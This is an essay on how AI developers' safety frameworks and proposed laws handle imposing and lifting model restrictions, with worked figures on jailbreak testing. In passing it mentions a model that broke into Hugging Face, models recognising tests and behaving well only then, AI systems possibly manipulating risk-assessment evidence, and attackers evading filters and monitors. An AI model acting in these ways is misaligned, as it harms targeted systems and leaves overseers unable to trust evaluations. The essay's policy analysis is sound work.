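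The July policy commits Anthropic to keeping its ASL-3 protections, or replacing them with "equally or more robust measures over time", once a model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. No test result would end the protections for a model above that threshold, though a developer could still argue that a particular model is below it, as Anthropic might have done for Claude Opus 4.

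That promise concerns how hard the safeguards are to defeat more than how much they block, so Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filters in August without obviously breaking it. The policy also does not explain how to compare the robustness of two filters that block different things, so an outsider would struggle to show that a change had broken the promise.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

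The promises to delay depend on the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes, or expects, AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely.

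"Double" here means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. Two such years multiply it by $9^2 = 81$, so a year at the doubled rate would have to multiply it by 81, rather than by $2 \times 9 = 18$.

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July the company changed the definition again, so that the threshold is no longer met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it by the same amount.

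On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says this model probably does not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold's definition includes expected progress. But the delay clause applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, and an expectation about "future models" does not show whether one is imminent. Even if one is, the clause also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which would be hard to find in late 2026.

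METR, an outside reviewer, had already disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier set of models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data. Whether a restriction tied to that threshold applied could therefore have depended on which of the two organizations made the judgment.

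Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case rests largely on the risk that competitors already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Outside review is required only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions, but the trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. They can publish anything except confidential information, but they cannot overrule the company.

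The rules may soon change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

Anthropic has also restricted itself in ways that the policy did not clearly require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that it also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can check whether training starts in January, but to predict when releases will resume, they would need to know how Anthropic measures whether safety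 and security are keeping up.

### OpenAI's acceptable risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

The release rule applies to residual risk. If that risk is above "acceptable" levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". This is a lifting condition in form, but the framework does not define an acceptable level of risk or a measure of sufficient mitigation. OpenAI could therefore release or withhold the same model, with the same test results, and comply with the text either way.

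OpenAI's framework is more specific about how a model enters a higher risk tier than about how it leaves one. OpenAI says it has treated models, including ChatGPT agent, as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. It also says some tests can help rule out a crossing, but it doesn't say which results would be enough to reverse an earlier precautionary rating.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic at specifying what would bring a restriction back. Each time it accepts a risk, it must write down its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For a cyber filter, such a condition might be a jailbreak that unlocks working exploits, or a tool that makes the model much more capable. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish details of its assessments, but the promise does not specifically include these conditions. If OpenAI published them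 with each release, outsiders could tell it when one had been met.

OpenAI's regular review is fairly weak. Every six months the company decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models, and it can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Residual risk can rise without such a change, for instance when attackers find a better jailbreak. A separate clause requires a new assessment when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think its original reasoning has been seriously undermined, but this depends on someone noticing the problem between reviews.

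### A score limit at xAI and a safety case at Google DeepMind

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made a post-mitigation score the test for release. xAI could deploy a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. An outsider with the same questions could check the result, which nobody can do with "sufficiently minimize".

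The numerical limit is hard to defend. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries and rewordings succeed independently, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting an answer, since $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$. The limit is also the same for a model that knows little about weapons and one that could guide an expert. Bowen and colleagues' comparison of chat models showed why such models should have different limits.

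Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relies on safety cases rather than a score limit. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before general release. A safety case can account for differences between models that a single score misses. But the company itself judges what is adequate, and the framework does not specify how much a rejected safety case must improve to be accepted.

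### What twelve company frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much such documents commit companies to. They scored each of 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations, they also quoted the relevant text and suggested improvements.

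The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, although versions of the study differ on this figure. The scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not its quality, and some of the scoring is subjective. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the 34% does not describe its current policy.

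The results on risk tolerance matter most for lifting restrictions. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining one. Copying from rivals would help less here than in governance, where the combined best practice across companies reached 75%, compared with only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to tie their risk tolerance to pairs of measurements. One measures the danger, such as a model's score on exploit writing, and the other measures the controls, such as how often expert attackers get past the filters. If the danger reaches a set level, the controls must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company pauses. A condition for lifting a restriction could use the same pair, with the restriction ending once the controls reach the level required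 for that level of danger.

California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer that writes "as appropriate" risks much less than one that writes "fewer than one success in 1,000 attempts," which a regulator could enforce. To remove that incentive, a law would have to require every developer to state a figure.

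### Public rules and proposals

The EU comes closest to requiring the comparison that should guide a decision to lift a restriction. Under the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it sets itself. Its report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act.

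Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Before the Commission does so, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Act thus describes how a developer can avoid a restriction, but not what evidence would end one already in force.

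American rules imposed fewer restrictions that could be lifted. The executive order of 2 June 2026 made government review of new models voluntary, so developers could decline a review without facing a restriction under it. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban and relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither measure would have given Anthropic a procedure for challenging the export controls on Fable 5.

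UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would require officials to rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The state could halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control, but it would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the state would have to investigate after each use of the power and update its safety guidance. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the order would stay in force during appeals, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act.

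If such a rule had governed the June order, the government would have had to explain why it could not block only cyber requests to Fable 5, and why it included Mythos 5.

"Imminent danger has passed" is still a narrow test. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the danger may pass when someone cuts off its network access, even though the model would behave the same way if reconnected. Emergency powers should end at that point, but other rules must then govern whether the model gets its access back. Under the proposal's rules, licensed independent verifiers would test models continuously against mandatory standards and give the state their unredacted findings.

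California had not enacted any of this. The framework was unveiled on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these were recommendations to a legislature that would return on 7 December, although both the outgoing and incoming governors supported them.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation, from risk assessments to limits on the pace of development. Mathur reports that regulators could block releases, internal training and internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. That would cover models the public never used, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

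Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A waiting period has the clearest lifting condition because it ends on a known date, but reaching that date doesn't show that the model is safe. The wait gives testers time, and if they find a serious problem on the 80th day, someone needs a separate power to extend the restriction.

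Calvin, quoted by thezvi, complained that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. If Calvin is reading the bill correctly, whoever wanted to impose a restriction would have to justify it, and developers would seldom need to argue for lifting one.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar takes the opposite approach and would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. It deliberately does not allow any evidence to end the ban. This makes sense if one thinks no test could show such a system to be safe, but it is a poor model for restrictions on particular capabilities, where safeguards and outside circumstances change.

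### What a safety case for lifting must contain

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that a safety case can use. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A case for letting the public use a model's hacking skills could not rely on the first argument, because the model would have the ability, and the third does not cover human attackers.

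Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how such an argument is structured. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, some with supporting claims, and lists limitations. One main claim is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself and an alignment assessment.

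Four moderately good reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they could not all fail in the same way. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them might undermine both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A reader should check whether the conclusion still holds if this is true.

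The report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may find errors, but it cannot count as independent because Claude is the system being assessed. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might manipulate key evidence once they do much of the work behind risk assessments.

A Risk Report argues that the present arrangements are acceptable. A case for lifting a restriction has to argue for a change, so it needs a comparison as well. In outline, it should contain:

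1. The exact change, such as "any customer may ask the model for penetration testing", and who gains access as a result.
2. The harms that the restriction was meant to prevent, including any that it turned out to prevent by accident.
3. The model's ability without safeguards, measured with strong elicitation, and what attackers can already get elsewhere.
4. The performance of the remaining safeguards against attackers whose methods the developer did not train on, before and after the change.
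5. An estimate of the residual risk after the change, set against a tolerance fixed beforehand.
6. The findings that would make the argument fail, who is watching for them, and how fast the restriction can return.
7. The verdict of a reviewer who does not gain from the release.

The fifth item determines how much testing the fourth needs. Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious misuse every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and expects 50 serious attempts a year, each lasting about a working week. The share of attempts that succeed must then be no more than

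$$\frac{0.1}{50} = 0.002$$

or 0.2%. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this through testing alone would take 1,500 independent week-long attacks without a success. At 40 hours each, that is 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of work for one person.

Other safeguards can make the task manageable. If monitoring stops nine in ten of the attackers who get past the filters, the filters can let 2% through. The developer then needs 150 failed attacks, which would take about three person-years of work, or three months for a team of 12. The developer also needs evidence that monitoring stops nine in ten. That evidence has to come from attackers who have beaten the filters, because they may also be better than average at avoiding monitors.

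These figures are invented, and nobody can predict the number of serious attackers precisely. Writing them down still helps because, unlike a standard of "acceptable risk", specific figures let critics work out how the limit should change if they disagree. For example, a critic who expects 500 attempts a year can calculate that the limit should be ten times stricter.

### Fixed conditions and training to the test

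People who want restrictions lifted sometimes object that unless the developer says what would lead it to lift a restriction, no amount of research by customers or outside testers can show that the restriction is unnecessary. The security researchers who wanted broader access to OpenAI's cyber models could count how often attackers got the same help from open-weight models, but OpenAI had not said how high that count would have to be for it to broaden access.

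The objection is right about accountability, but its logic goes too far. Even if a developer hasn't said when it would lift a restriction, a critic can show that the restriction does little good, whether or not the developer agrees, for example by demonstrating that everything it blocks is freely available and will remain so. The critic cannot show, however, that the developer is breaking its word by keeping the restriction. The lack of a stated condition also doesn't make the restriction wrong, since developers sometimes have to act before they know what evidence will settle the matter.

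Developers reply that a fixed condition encourages them to train to the test. A company that knows which 100 questions will be used to decide on a release can train the model to refuse those 100. SecureBio's second test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how quickly a single result can change.

Fixed procedures can also hinder good testing. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company once finished a round three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance because it thought such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. By 2026 it also considered fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

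Even without training on the questions, a developer can pass a fixed test by retaking it. xAI's limit is fewer than one answer in 20, so on a test with 100 restricted questions, a model would pass if it answered four or fewer. A model whose true answer rate is 8% should fail, but it has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes ten versions that are no better and tests each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 61%.

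A better condition would require 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, so a developer could accept no more than one answer in 100. The model with a true rate of 8% would then pass only about 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passed would be 2.3%. However, a model with a true rate of 1% would fail about a quarter of the time, and the developer would need a longer test to show that its rate was below 5%.

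Statistical methods cannot make up for a developer knowing the test questions, so someone else has to choose them after the model is final. The objection about training to the test is therefore a reason to withhold the questions, but not the standard. A developer could announce the highest attack success rate it will accept, the kind of attacker, the hours allowed and the level of confidence without knowing which attacks the testers will try.

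Anthropic set itself one target of this kind in February 2026, when it aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers. Such a target is hard to memorise because the participants keep looking for new jailbreaks.

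Anthropic judged its own success, and no restriction depended on the result. If meeting a condition would end a restriction, the developer would have a strong interest in the result, so the outside reviewer should judge the result as well as choose the attacks. The standard could also change as testers learn more, provided the developer announces and explains the change before seeing the model's results.
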